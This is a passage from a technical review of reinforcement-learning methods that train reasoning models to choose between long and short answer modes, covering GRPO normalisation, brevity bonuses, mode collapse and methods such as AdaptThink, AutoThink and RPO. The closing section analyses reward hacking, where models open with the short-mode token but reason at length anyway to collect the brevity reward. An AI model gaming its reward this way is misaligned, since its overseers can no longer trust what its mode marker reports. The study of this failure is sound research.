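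The penalty on each long answer grows as long answers become rare, but fewer answers then receive it. If every control token has the same weight, the group's total push on the long token's logit is $-\sqrt{k(8-k)}$ with the division and $-\gamma k(8-k)/8$ without it. From $k=4$ to $k=7$, the push shrinks by a third with the division and by more than half without it. The division therefore preserves more of the push against long answers as they become rare.

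### Every question gets an equal vote

On a single question, the division changes how fast the model learns but not which policy is best. Davis and Recht prove that, with rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO approximately maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{P}$, where $P$ is the chance of a correct answer, while the undivided version maximises $P$. Both quantities increase with $P$, so the same policy maximises both. The same reasoning applies to a question that both modes always solve, with the chance of a short answer in place of $P$, so either version would eventually make every answer to that question short, as the trainer intended.

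The division does more harm when many questions share one choice of mode, as they do just after the warm-up. Suppose both modes always solve an easy question, only the long mode solves a hard one, and the model samples four answers to each question in each mode. The division rescales the gap between modes on both questions, so each long answer scores −1 on the easy question and +1 on the hard one, and one easy question cancels one hard question. Without the division, the long answers score −0.25 and +0.75 when γ = 0.5, so it takes three easy questions to cancel a hard one. When γ = 0.01, it takes 199.

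Other work describes the same loss of information. *GDPO* (2026) points out that rewards of 0 and 1 give the same normalised advantages as rewards of 0 and 2. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with only two rollouts, this normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards.

A single wrong answer changes the result, because the gap between right and wrong then dominates the standard deviation. In a group with four short correct answers, three long correct ones and one long wrong one, with γ at 0.01, the short correct answers score 0.38 and the long correct ones 0.37, so the bonus has almost no effect. A tiny bonus therefore acts like a large one mainly on questions the model has mastered. The problem grows as training raises accuracy, because only 17% of groups of eight are entirely correct when each answer is right 80% of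 the time, but 66% are when each is right 95% of the time.

Fang and colleagues avoided dividing by the standard deviation because it favours very easy and very hard questions. They did not mention the brevity bonus, but the all-correct group is an extreme case of the same bias, since the division enlarges differences in reward more when they are small. Liu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning more commonly computes the standard deviation over a whole batch. This would scale all questions equally and preserve the size of the bonus relative to an error.

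### Experiments on response length

Kassenaar and colleagues call the effect the normalization-amplification problem and dropped the division to avoid it. In their reward, a correct answer of 256 tokens earns 1.25 in the briefest mode and 1.18 in the middle one. In a group split evenly between correct 256-token answers in these two modes, the division would turn advantages of ±0.035 into ±1.

The most direct tests come from models with no control token, trained to write shorter responses. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model using GRPO with the division, and gave correct answers a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity. In one run, average length on MATH-500 fell from 5,553 tokens to 2,255 and accuracy fell from 88.8% to 84.4%. In another run, which differed only in its random seed, length fell to 591 tokens and accuracy to 59.6%. Runs that also applied a length term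 to wrong answers all collapsed, even when the term's weight was 0.01. The paper treats this term as the main cause, but the bonus alone led to collapse in one of two runs, so this is hard to establish. The paper's explanation also assumes that longer wrong answers lose more reward, but under the reward function it prints, the shortest wrong answers lose the most.

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, added a length penalty to standard GRPO and tested it on the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. On GSM8K, responses shrank from 1,683 tokens to 421 and accuracy fell from 81.2% to 76.1%. On AIME 2025, responses became only 16% shorter and accuracy rose slightly, from 21.9% to 23.3%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards would produce this pattern, because easy problems supply most of the all-correct groups. Another possible explanation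 is that responses to easy problems have more text that can be cut.

But the division doesn't always shorten responses. *ExpThink* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) halved the reward for a correct answer if it was more than 10% longer than the shortest correct answer found so far, and divided advantages by the number of correct answers in the group. Dividing by the standard deviation instead raised average length on MATH-500 from 1,417 tokens to 1,870. This compares two kinds of division, so it is little evidence of what happens without any, but it does show that a model can be trained with a large brevity bonus and divided advantages without collapsing. With the paper's own divisor, lowering the reward for a longer correct answer from 0.7 to 0.3 reduced accuracy on MATH-500 from 84.8% to 70.4%.

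### When a right answer scores below zero

Leaving out the division does not stop correct long answers from getting negative advantages. Subtracting the mean is enough. In a Thinkless group with $s$ correct short answers and $w$ wrong answers of either kind, a correct long answer scores below zero when

$$\frac{w}{s} < \frac{\gamma}{2-\gamma}.$$

When γ is 0.5, this means fewer than one wrong answer for every three correct short ones. The correct long answers are therefore penalised in a group with four correct short answers, three correct long ones and one wrong one.

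In *DRPO*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) consider such negative scores the root cause of the accuracy lost to length penalties. In their example, three of six answers are correct, and these are 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens long. A length penalty reduces their rewards from 1 each to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, while wrong answers get 0. The longest correct answer's advantage then falls from 1 to −0.17. Li and colleagues propose comparing the lengths of correct answers only with one another, so that a long correct answer gets a weaker but still positive signal.

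But a negative score is less damaging than it looks. Liu and colleagues include the standard proof that subtracting a baseline from the rewards leaves the expected update unchanged, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the response. The model's preference therefore comes from the gap between the two modes' scores, and scores of −0.25 for long answers and +0.25 for short ones have the same average effect as scores of 0 and 0.5.

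Length weighting breaks this equivalence. If every correct long answer scores −0.25, dividing by length gives the shortest traces the largest penalty per token. Training then discourages the most concise long reasoning, the opposite of a brevity bonus's purpose. If those answers score 0, training neither encourages nor discourages them. Keeping correct answers at or above zero can therefore help, even though the sign of a score has no meaning on its own.

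### Adding the bonus after the comparison

Xu and colleagues use this idea in a method they call Correctness-Preserving Advantage Shaping. They start from Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and teach them both modes with about 600,000 long and 600,000 short solutions. During reinforcement learning, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, in either mode. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages, including the division by the standard deviation, and only then does the short mode get its bonus:

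$$A_i = \begin{cases} A_i^{\text{GRPO}} + \delta & \text{if response } i \text{ is correct and short,}\\ A_i^{\text{GRPO}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A correct long answer can't score below zero, because no answer in its group has a higher reward. When every answer in the group is correct, all the GRPO advantages are zero, so short answers get δ and long answers get zero. The bonus is added after GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so a small δ stays small.

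The bonus still makes the long mode less likely, because raising the short token's probability lowers the long token's. In an all-correct group with four answers in each mode, when the model is equally likely to choose either mode, the push on the long token's logit is −2δ. Thinkless gives −2γ in the same group, which is the same push if the two bonuses are equal. Standard GRPO with the Thinkless reward gives −4 regardless of the bonus. If δ were 0.1, the shaping would make the push 20 times weaker than in standard GRPO, but the model would still gradually stop using the long mode on a question that both modes always solve.

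The shaping also changes how much accuracy a short answer may lose. Let $p_S$ and $p_L$ be the chances of a right answer in the short and the long mode, and σ the standard deviation of the 0-or-1 rewards on the question. On average, and with equal weights on the control token, training favours the short mode when

$$p_S\,(1+\delta\sigma) > p_L.$$

Since σ is at most 0.5, a δ of 0.1 would allow the short mode to be at most about 5% less accurate in relative terms, compared with 25% under Thinkless with γ at 0.5. The allowance shrinks as the model masters a question, because σ shrinks too. Dividing by a smaller σ enlarges the penalty for a rare mistake, but it no longer enlarges a small preference for brevity. In a group with seven right answers and one wrong one, the right answers score 0.38 and the wrong one −2.65, a gap of about 3, which is much larger than the bonus of 0.1.

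Xu and colleagues compared training with and without the shaping. With it, responses grew faster at first and reached a higher peak, then shrank to about the same length as without it. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was consistently higher with the shaping. This fits their claim that the shaping protects long reasoning early in training, when the model is still learning where long reasoning helps. Since both versions ended at a similar length, the comparison is better evidence that the shaping improves accuracy than that it prevents collapse.

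### Adjusting the length weighting

The second part of the method, Length-Aware Gradient Regulation, replaces GRPO's division by response length with an adjustable weight. Every token in response $i$, of length $T_i$, gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{T_i^{-\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{G} T_j^{-\beta}},$$

where $M$ is a constant and β is between 0 and 1. (This β is unrelated to the strength of GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model.) At β = 1 the weighting resembles GRPO's, and at β = 0 every token in the group counts equally. The control token's weight is multiplied by a further factor, λ.

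The effect of β depends on how much response length differs between the modes. On MATH-500, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 10,441 tokens when it always reasoned at length and 2,320 when it never did. The table compares a long and a short response at these lengths.

| β | Weight of the control token, long ÷ short | Weight of the whole response, long ÷ short |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 1.0 |
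| 0.4 | 0.55 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 4.5 |

A single exponent can't equalise both columns. Lowering β gives the control token for long reasoning a fairer weight but lets long traces dominate answer training. DeGRPO avoids this conflict by weighting the control token separately from the answer.

In the experiments, values of β near 1 encouraged short answers and values near 0 encouraged long ones. Xu and colleagues got the best balance of accuracy and length at 0.4. This is slightly closer to the long-answer end, as one would expect if length weighting works against the long mode, although changing β also changes how the model learns to write its answers.

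They then varied λ. At λ = 1, the mix of long and short answers hardly changed during training, which they attributed to the many other tokens diluting the signal on the control token. At λ = 10, the model learned a stable choice between the modes. Larger values made the model settle on the long mode too early, as a large control-token weight does in DeGRPO, and it used more tokens than necessary.

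The two papers give the control token similar weight in long responses. With Xu and colleagues' λ of 10, the control token of a 10,441-token response counts for about 1/1,044 as much as the rest of the response, compared with 1/1,000 in DeGRPO. For a short response of 2,320 tokens, their weight is 1/232, so their control token has more influence there.

### Why a weak signal did not cause collapse

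With λ at 1, the control token had little influence and the mix of modes barely changed. In Thinkless, the control token also had little influence under ordinary GRPO, but the long mode nearly vanished within 120 updates. The two experiments shared much of their set-up, including the training questions, number of rollouts, length limit, optimiser and learning rate.

The signal was weaker for Xu and colleagues than in Thinkless. At the average lengths on MATH-500, the control token in Thinkless counted for about 1/990 as much as the rest of a short response and 1/6,200 as much as the rest of a long one. With λ at 1, the figures for Xu and colleagues are 1/2,320 and 1/10,441. A signal about half as strong should delay a collapse but would not normally prevent one.

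A better explanation is that the reward and the length weighting favoured the same mode in Thinkless but different modes in Xu and colleagues' experiments. With the default bonus of 0.5, the warmed-up Thinkless model had an average reward on MATH-500 of 0.46 in the short mode and 0.25 in the long mode. Length weighting also favoured short answers. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the short mode was 20 percentage points less accurate than the long mode on the same test, and correct answers earned equal rewards before the small bonus, so the reward favoured long answers on many questions. If they tested λ with β at 0.4, the remaining length weighting weakly favoured short ones. The two effects could largely cancel in the average mix of modes, even while individual questions needed different modes. A larger λ would then help the model learn which questions need which mode.

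On this reading, collapse requires something that pushes the choice of mode the same way on most questions. But MATH-500 is only a stand-in for the training problems, and the two models had different starting points and warm-ups. Updates to the answers may also have shifted the choice of mode. A cleaner test would start from the same warmed-up model for each reward and keep the length weighting and the weight on the control token fixed.

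## When one mode stops being sampled, and how to keep both

Training can only judge a mode by the responses the model samples in it. If the model chooses the long mode with probability $p$, a group of $G$ rollouts contains no long answer with probability

$$(1-p)^G.$$

| Long share | No long answer in 8 rollouts | No long answer in 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 3% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% |
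| 1% | 92% | 85% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% |

When a group has no long answer, training compares its short answers only with one another, so the group provides no information about which mode is better. When the Thinkless model collapsed under ordinary GRPO, fewer than ten of its 1,024 rollouts were long, so at least 119 of the 128 groups in that update had no long answer.

An occasional long answer is weak evidence, because even a long mode that is right 80% of the time fails once in five attempts. At a long share of 1%, the model would need about 300 rollouts of a question to have a 95% chance of sampling even one long answer. With equal weights on the control token, the average push still has the right sign, but its size is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the long share, so it is 25 times smaller at 1% than at an even split.

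A mode also needs samples to improve, because the model learns only from answers it writes. The common mode therefore gets better while the rare one stays as it was, and this alone can widen the reward gap between them. Kassenaar and colleagues describe using a single mode as stable under this kind of training and using a mixture as unstable.

Once a mode stops being sampled, neither a bonus for that mode nor a penalty on the common one solves the problem. The bonus has no rollouts to apply to. If all eight rollouts in a group use the common mode, the penalty lowers their rewards equally, and subtracting the group's mean cancels it.

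Reasoning models start out with this problem, because they almost never answer briefly unless prompted to. When Zhang and colleagues trained a DeepSeek model with ordinary GRPO as a comparison for AdaptThink, its average response on MATH-500 shrank to around 3,500 tokens as the model stopped writing traces that overran the length limit. Responses then grew longer again, and the model never started using the short mode.

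### Sampling half the answers in each mode

AdaptThink forces the first token so that eight of the 16 rollouts for each question are short and eight are long. This guarantees that the two modes can be compared, but the rollouts no longer reflect how often the model would choose each one. For example, a model that would answer briefly 1% of the time gives brief answers in half the rollouts.

Zhang and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling, which weights each sample by how likely the model was to produce it. They divide the response's probability under the model by its probability under the forced scheme. At the start of an update, the tokens after the first have the same probability under both, so only the control token $c$ matters:

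$$\text{weight} = \frac{P(c \mid x)}{0.5}.$$

If the model samples the short mode 1% of the time, each short rollout gets a weight of 0.02 and each long one a weight of 1.98. The eight short rollouts then have a total weight of 0.16, which is the average number of short answers in 16 rollouts sampled without forcing the mode.

The average gradient on the control token is therefore still proportional to $p(1-p)$ times the reward gap, as in free sampling. This assumes that a long trace can begin only with the word that opens the forced long rollouts. Forced sampling with this correction makes the signal steadier but no larger on average. When 1% of the model's answers are short, free sampling would produce no short answer in 85% of groups and usually just one, at full weight, in the rest. AdaptThink gets eight in every group, each with a small weight.

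The limit that the loss places on the weight may partly explain how a token's probability starts to rise from near zero. The loss ignores updates that would push a weight below 0.8 further down or one above 1.2 further up. While the short token's probability is below 40%, right short answers can raise it but wrong ones can't lower it. Above 60%, wrong short answers can lower it but right ones can't raise it, so the limit should also keep the probability near 50%. The trained 7-billion-parameter model went far beyond 60% on easy problems, so other parts of training must have contributed, such as updates to the answers or updates from other questions.

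The following table compares that model with the original one, with average tokens in brackets.

| Test set | Original, long mode | Original, forced short | AdaptThink | AdaptThink's long share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.9% (682) | 85.1% (283) | 91.0% (309) | 0.4% |
| MATH-500 | 90.2% (3,674) | 80.6% (697) | 92.0% (1,875) | 23.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 53.5% (10,306) | 24.2% (1,929) | 55.6% (8,599) | 93.7% |

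On GSM8K, nearly every answer was short, and accuracy was about six points higher than in the original model's short mode. With training, the short answers had become more accurate than the original model's long answers while staying almost the same length.

Comparing the modes once, before training, worked much worse. Zhang and colleagues sampled both modes on every training problem, kept correct answers from the mode with the higher success rate, and fine-tuned the model on them. Average accuracy fell by 3.7 points for the larger model and 5.1 for the smaller one. This baseline also used a different kind of training, so we can't attribute the whole loss to judging the modes too early.

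*R-4B* (2025), which describes a model for images and text, likewise samples two equal groups for every question, one in each mode. Kassenaar and colleagues force the mode of rollouts only during the first updates, then let the model choose.

### Bringing out both modes with an ellipsis

A prompt can also make a reasoning model answer briefly some of the time. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this with AutoThink by adding three dots after the opening thinking tag. (Their paper shares its main title, *Learning When to Think*, with Kassenaar and colleagues' paper.) Without further training, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model then sometimes closed the thinking section at once and sometimes wrote a full trace. Over five mathematics sets, its average response fell from 10,633 tokens to 7,453, and its accuracy fell from 48.6% to 44.2%.

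The ellipsis gets the model to use both modes, but not to choose sensibly between them. Tu and colleagues sorted MATH-500 into eight levels of difficulty and found about the same share of short answers at each. Telling the model to decide according to difficulty didn't help. The size of the effect also depends on the model. Qwen3-8B answered briefly about 13% of the time, but Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which had much more reinforcement learning, did so only 0.5% of the time.

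AutoThink then trains the model in three stages. All three start from the same basic reward:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 1 | 0 |
| Short | 2 | −1 |

With $p_S$ and $p_L$ again standing for accuracy in the two modes, the short mode earns more on average when

$$p_S > \frac{1+p_L}{3}.$$

If the long mode is right 80% of the time, the short mode must be right more than 60% of the time to earn more reward. On hard questions, where the long mode might be right only 20% of the time, the short mode needs more than 40%, so it must be more accurate than the long mode. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 48.6% when it reasoned and 37.5% with a prompt that suppressed reasoning, well below the 49.5% the short mode would need. A model that can't yet tell questions apart would therefore earn more by always reasoning. In Tu and colleagues' test, the model trained with this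 reward alone quickly collapsed into the long mode, while a version that also rewarded brevity collapsed into the short one.

The first stage prevents this by adjusting the reward to the mix of modes in the whole batch. Let $z$ be the long share of the batch. When $z$ is above one half, every long answer, right or wrong, loses

$$d = \min\bigl(1,\; 2(z - 0.5)\bigr).$$

When 70% of answers are long, for example, each long answer loses 0.4 in reward. When most answers are short, the short ones lose reward in a similar way, and correct ones lose twice as much as wrong ones.

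This penalty works only with the ellipsis, because it cancels out in a group where every answer is long. Only groups with both modes can shift the balance. Skywork gave short answers 0.5% of the time, so about 96% of groups of eight would contain none. The few mixed groups were apparently enough, since the share of short answers rose sharply between updates 100 and 200.

The penalty's starting point sets how large a mode's share can get before it is penalized, not the share of long responses that training should produce. Tu and colleagues tried starting the penalty at 20% for both modes, and after 200 updates the long share was 51%. When they started it at 50%, the long share was 54%. When they started it at 80%, the penalty could never exceed 0.4, and the model ended up reasoning at length on everything.

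In the second stage, the trainer removes the balancing and doubles the length limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens. The basic reward had caused collapse at the start of training but no longer did, perhaps because short answers had improved and the model had begun to tell easy problems from hard ones. The third stage raises the limit to 24,000 tokens and slightly favours brevity in right answers. A right answer loses about 0.05 in reward for being one standard deviation longer than the other right answers to the same question, while a wrong answer gains about as much for being longer than the other wrong ones.

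The table shows accuracy and token counts, averaged over the five sets. DeepScaleR here is a model that its developers had already trained extensively on the question set of the same name.

| Starting model | Ordinary prompt | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 1.5 billion | 48.6% (10,633) | 45.6% (6,465) | 51.4% (7,295) | 51.7% (5,108) |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | 64.4% (7,815) | 61.2% (4,274) | 65.5% (4,979) | 64.8% (4,635) |
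| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion | 56.7% (5,817) | 50.8% (6,666) | 57.3% (5,277) | 55.7% (4,893) |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 70.5% (9,053) | 68.2% (3,966) | 69.7% (4,719) | 68.8% (3,974) |

The second stage restores accuracy lost in the first. When Tu and colleagues skipped it for the smallest DeepSeek model, accuracy ended at 47.6% instead of 51.7%. But not all of the gains over the ordinary prompt come from choosing a mode. DeepScaleR, which was trained from the same DeepSeek model with longer reinforcement learning, reached 56.7% without a short mode. The two models that already had such training lost one or two percentage points of accuracy by the end of AutoThink, although Skywork's responses became 56% shorter.

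### Rewarding uncertainty first and certainty later

AdaThinking-E acts on the control token itself. Wang and colleagues built it after ordinary GRPO had driven their document-reading model to answer everything briefly. They measure the model's uncertainty about the mode by its entropy,

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 at an even split, 0.47 at 90% and 0.08 at 99%. The reward for the control token in mode $m$ is

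$$E_m = w_m\bigl[(1-s)\,H + s\,(1-H)\bigr] + P(\text{long}) + P(\text{short}).$$

Here $s$ rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 during training and passes one half after 40% of the 2,000 updates. Early in training, the bracketed expression is large when the model is undecided, and later it is large when the model is certain. The last two terms discourage the model from starting with anything other than a control token. The weight $w_m$, between 1 and 2, is larger for the mode that did better on the question.

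Wang and colleagues say that the early reward encourages exploration, but the formula works less directly than that. At any moment, the entropy is the same for both modes on a question. If training treats $E_m$ as a fixed number, as it treats an ordinary advantage, the average push on the long token's logit is

$$p(1-p)\,(w_L - w_S)\,\bigl[(1-s)H + s(1-H)\bigr].$$

The sign depends only on the weights, while entropy controls how fast the model acts on them. A model that leans one way early in training therefore keeps moving that way, but more slowly, and nothing pulls it back to an even split. Later, the bracketed term favours questions on which the model has nearly decided, which makes those decisions firmer.

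The weights come from comparing the two modes within each group of 16 rollouts, and this comparison is unreliable when one mode is rare. In Wang and colleagues' example, the model writes 15 long answers, 13 of them right, and one short answer, which is also right. The short mode's accuracy is 100% and the long mode's is 87%, but a mode that is right only half the time would also score 100% on half of its single-answer samples. The method therefore favours the more common mode when both are accurate and one has at least 11 of the 16 rollouts.

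The caution about a single answer is justified, but the remedy is more doubtful because it strengthens a habit the model may have picked up by chance. Eight forced short answers would have settled the matter. A worse problem is that, under the formulas in the appendix, a mode with no samples gets the same lowest accuracy value as a mode that failed every time. If all 16 answers are short and right, the short token gets twice the weight of the long one. The comparison works only while the model samples both modes, so the slow start to training has to keep both in use.

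Wang and colleagues tested the schedule on Qwen2.5-VL-7B using ChartQA, which has questions about charts, and OCR-Reasoning, which has harder problems about images with text. The share of long responses is in brackets.

| Reward for the control token | ChartQA | OCR-Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (warm-up only) | 87.6% (9%) | 21.6% (10%) |
| For uncertainty throughout | 88.1% (76%) | 23.7% (48%) |
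| For certainty throughout | 87.8% (0%) | 18.7% (0%) |
| For uncertainty, then certainty | 89.1% (24%) | 26.5% (62%) |

The collapse in the third row is expected from the formula. The warmed-up model already tended to give short answers, and rewarding certainty from the start sped up that shift. When the reward favoured uncertainty throughout, the model reasoned more on the easier set than on the harder one. Only the schedule produced a sensible difference between the two sets.

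On all eight document tests, the finished model did at least as well when it chose its own mode as when Wang and colleagues forced either one. The margins were often small. On OCR-Reasoning, for example, the model scored 26.5% when it chose and 26.1% when it had to reason every time, though choosing also used 88 fewer tokens per question. The rules for the weights include human judgements about when to think, although Wang and colleagues present the method as free of them. If both modes do badly on a question, the rules favour the long one, and if both do moderately well, they favour the short one.

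### Training nothing but the control token

Kim and colleagues go furthest in separating the choice of mode from the answer. Their method, Root-token Policy Optimization (RPO), starts after the warm-up and samples 16 rollouts per question, eight forced into each mode. The model writes full answers so that a program can check them, but only the control token's probability enters the loss.

Every rollout in a mode gets the same reward on a given question. If $C_S(x)$ and $C_L(x)$ are the numbers of right answers out of eight, the rewards are

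$$r_S(x) = \left(1+\tfrac{1}{16}\right) C_S(x), \qquad r_L(x) = C_L(x).$$

The extra sixteenth mildly favours short answers, to save computation. Because all eight rewards are equal, standardising them within one question would leave nothing to learn from. RPO therefore pools each mode's rewards over the eight questions in a batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation.

This removes the preference for short answers. Write $k$ for the factor $1 + 1/16$. Multiplying every short reward by $k$ also multiplies their mean and standard deviation by $k$:

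$$a_S(x) = \frac{k\,C_S(x) - k\,\bar C_S}{k\,\sigma(C_S)} = \frac{C_S(x) - \bar C_S}{\sigma(C_S)}.$$

The cancellation is exact except for the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A preference of any size would cancel in the same way, as does any overall difference in accuracy between the modes. If the short mode were right half as often on every question, its advantages would not change.

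What remains is how a question ranks within each mode. Leaving aside the penalty for drifting from the warmed-up model, a question pushes the long token's logit by

$$\tfrac12\bigl[(1-p)\,a_L(x) - p\,a_S(x)\bigr].$$

When the split is even, this makes the long mode more likely on questions that rank higher among long answers than among short ones. The following example shows the pushes for an invented batch with equal numbers of three kinds of question.

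| Question | Right in long mode | Right in short mode | $a_L$ | $a_S$ | Push on the long token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | +0.71 | +1.37 | −0.17 |
| Medium | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | +0.71 | −0.39 | +0.27 |
| Very hard | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 | −1.41 | −0.98 | −0.11 |

The first two results are sensible, but on the very hard question the model learns to answer briefly even though only the long mode ever succeeds. If there were only two kinds of question, in equal numbers, and one were easier than the other in both modes, every $a$ would be +1 or −1 and the push would be zero for both kinds. Kim and colleagues build their training set from equal numbers of easy and hard questions, so what the model learns must come from variation within each half.

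The formulas also don't push the model towards either mode overall. The advantages in each mode add up to zero over a batch, so the pushes cancel if the model treats all questions alike. Yet during this stage, Qwen3-8B's average share of long answers on three mathematics sets fell from 57% to 45%, and its accuracy fell by 1.8 points. If the code follows the printed formulas, the stated preference for short answers can't explain the drop in long answers.

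RPO needs much less computation than AdaptThink, though mostly because it uses fewer questions. Kim and colleagues calculated the computation needed for a model of 8 billion parameters and put RPO's total at 2% of AdaptThink's. They assumed 40,000 questions for AdaptThink and 1,000 for RPO. They also included a supervised stage in AdaptThink's total, although AdaptThink doesn't have one. By the same method, running AdaptThink's reinforcement learning on 1,000 questions would take about 12,300 units of a million billion arithmetic operations each, against 10,200 for RPO with its warm-up. For the 2% figure, they also assumed a warm-up on 8,000 examples, the number used for a lighter form of fine-tuning. With the 40,000 examples used in the main experiments, RPO's total would be nearly 7% of AdaptThink's.

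Training on a single token saves memory. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Kim and colleagues estimate a peak of 41 gigabytes, compared with 147 when training on every token. The model's choice of mode also changes faster. After about 10,000 units of computation, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained on whole responses chose the long mode 90% of the time on MATH-500, with 80.8% accuracy. After about the same amount of computation, one RPO version chose it 43% of the time, with 80.4% accuracy, and another chose it 21% of the time, with 77.6% accuracy.

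The drawback is that RPO doesn't train either mode further after the warm-up, whereas AdaptThink's short answers on GSM8K improved by about six points during training.

### Does a rare mode deserve to survive?

A common objection to all these methods is that a mode may be rare because it is useless, in which case forcing the model to use it wastes computation or lowers accuracy. Kassenaar and colleagues attribute the collapse of their two-mode model on the Countdown puzzle to the puzzles' uniform difficulty, which left no difference in accuracy between the modes for the model to learn from. If neither mode is more accurate on any question, there is no benefit to keeping both in use.

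The objection is much weaker against forced sampling than against a reward for balance. AdaptThink samples both modes equally to the end of training, but it applies a correction so that the forcing doesn't change the average update. Its larger model still almost entirely stopped using long reasoning on GSM8K. Forced sampling uses extra tokens only during training. At the original model's lengths on MATH-500, a batch with half its answers forced long would use about three times as many tokens as one with only short answers.

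RPO forces half its samples without such a correction, and this does help keep a mode from disappearing. When the long token is very rare, the push on it is close to $\tfrac12 a_L(x)$, which depends almost entirely on whether the question is easier than average for the long mode, and hardly at all on whether long answers do better than short ones. So an easy question that both modes always solve would make long reasoning more likely.

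AutoThink's first stage explicitly rewards a balance between long reasoning and brief answers, which lowered the DeepScaleR model's accuracy by six points and lengthened its responses. The model regained those points in the second stage, after the balancing had stopped. An even split within a batch would be right only if about half the training questions suited each mode, which nobody knows in advance, so balancing makes more sense as a temporary measure than as a goal.

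Another approach is to protect a rare mode only if it is the more accurate one. Switch-Reasoner, by Fang, Fu and colleagues, has a batch-level rule that steps in when the more accurate mode falls below 20% of the rollouts. But accuracy over a whole batch can mislead, because a good model uses the long mode for harder questions. Suppose it answers the easiest 15% of questions briefly, with 95% accuracy, and reasons at length on the rest, with 60% accuracy. The rule would step in to protect short answers, even if every remaining question needed long reasoning. Switch-Reasoner avoids this mistake by also forcing attempts in both modes on each question.

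Early results can be a poor guide to whether a mode is worth keeping. Before training, AdaptThink's 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 79.0% on GSM8K in the long mode and 69.8% in the short mode. The nine-point gap was well above the five points that its reward allows, so on average the short mode looked like the one to drop. After 300 updates with half the samples forced short, the model answered 87% of these problems briefly and scored 83.1%. Dropping the short mode at the start would have been reasonable on the early evidence, but no one would then have discovered how well the model could do with it.

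## Long reasoning inside answers marked as short

Keeping both control tokens in use does not help if the model answers the same way after either one. It can open with the short token, reason at length anyway, and receive the brevity bonus if the answer is right. In *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, Gan, Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, the usual term for earning a reward in a way its designer did not intend.

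Unlike in mode collapse, the model still produces both control tokens, and it may even produce the short one more often on easy questions. But the short token no longer indicates how long the response will be. Counting control tokens would not reveal this problem, because the probability of each token given the question can look sensible even when the text that follows is nearly the same for both.

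### Why the reward invites it

During training, a program reads the mode from the first token and checks the final answer, but ignores the text in between. Suppose the model can write a full reasoning trace after the short token and be right as often as in the long mode. Let $p_S$ be the accuracy of an answer that is actually short, and $p_L$ the accuracy of long reasoning. The expected rewards under three of the schemes described earlier are as follows (leaving out AdaptThink's reference score, which is the same for every response).

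| Reward scheme | Honest short answer | Long reasoning, marked long | Long reasoning, marked short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinkless | $2p_S - 1$ | $(2-\gamma)p_L - 1$ | $2p_L - 1$ |
| AdaptThink | $p_S + \delta$ | $p_L$ | $p_L + \delta$ |
| AutoThink | $3p_S - 1$ | $p_L$ | $3p_L - 1$ |

Under all three methods, hidden reasoning earns more reward than an answer that is actually short wherever reasoning improves accuracy. It also earns more than openly marked reasoning under Thinkless and AdaptThink, but under AutoThink this is true only when $p_L$ is above one half, because a wrong answer marked short loses a point.

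Long reasoning can develop in answers marked as short without the model planning it. Some of these answers will happen to include a "Wait" and a check that catches a mistake, and training makes those tokens more likely. In AutoThink, a right answer earns one point more than a wrong one in the long mode and three points more in the short mode, so a check that corrects a mistake raises the reward more there. Zhang and colleagues worried that reinforcement learning would bring out reflection in AdaptThink's short answers for the same reason it lengthened DeepSeek's traces.

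### A second closing tag

The clearest case is AutoThink, whose reward does nothing to prevent long reasoning in answers marked short. Gan and colleagues tested the model from AutoThink's first training stage on AIME 2024. Answers marked short averaged 10,845 tokens, only 9% fewer than the 11,976 for answers marked long. The mark still had some effect on Minerva, another mathematics set, where answers marked short averaged 1,893 tokens and answers marked long averaged 4,212.

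In one example, the problem asks how many minutes Aya's nine-kilometre walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop. AutoThink's first token is the tag that closes the thinking section, so the program counts the response as short. The model then works through the problem with "Wait" and "Alternatively", writes the closing tag again, and gives the correct answer, 204. The second tag shows that this is an ordinary reasoning trace with an extra closing tag in front. The response would receive a reward of 2, whereas the same reasoning without the extra tag would receive 1.

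Tu and colleagues, who developed AutoThink, list this behaviour among its limitations. Their results show that the tag still controlled little in the finished 1.5-billion-parameter model. They forced the model to close the thinking section immediately and averaged the results over five mathematics sets.

| Model and prompt | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
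|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, thinking suppressed | 37.5% | 2,528 | 15.8% | 5,793 |
| AutoThink, choosing its mode | 51.7% | 5,108 | 34.6% | 9,514 |
| AutoThink, forced to be short | 50.9% | 4,722 | 32.7% | 8,668 |

Forcing the short mode saved only 8% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by less than a point. Tu and colleagues conclude that the model has learned to compress its reasoning internally. That may be part of the explanation, but a model that writes 8,668 tokens after closing its thinking section is still reasoning in the text.

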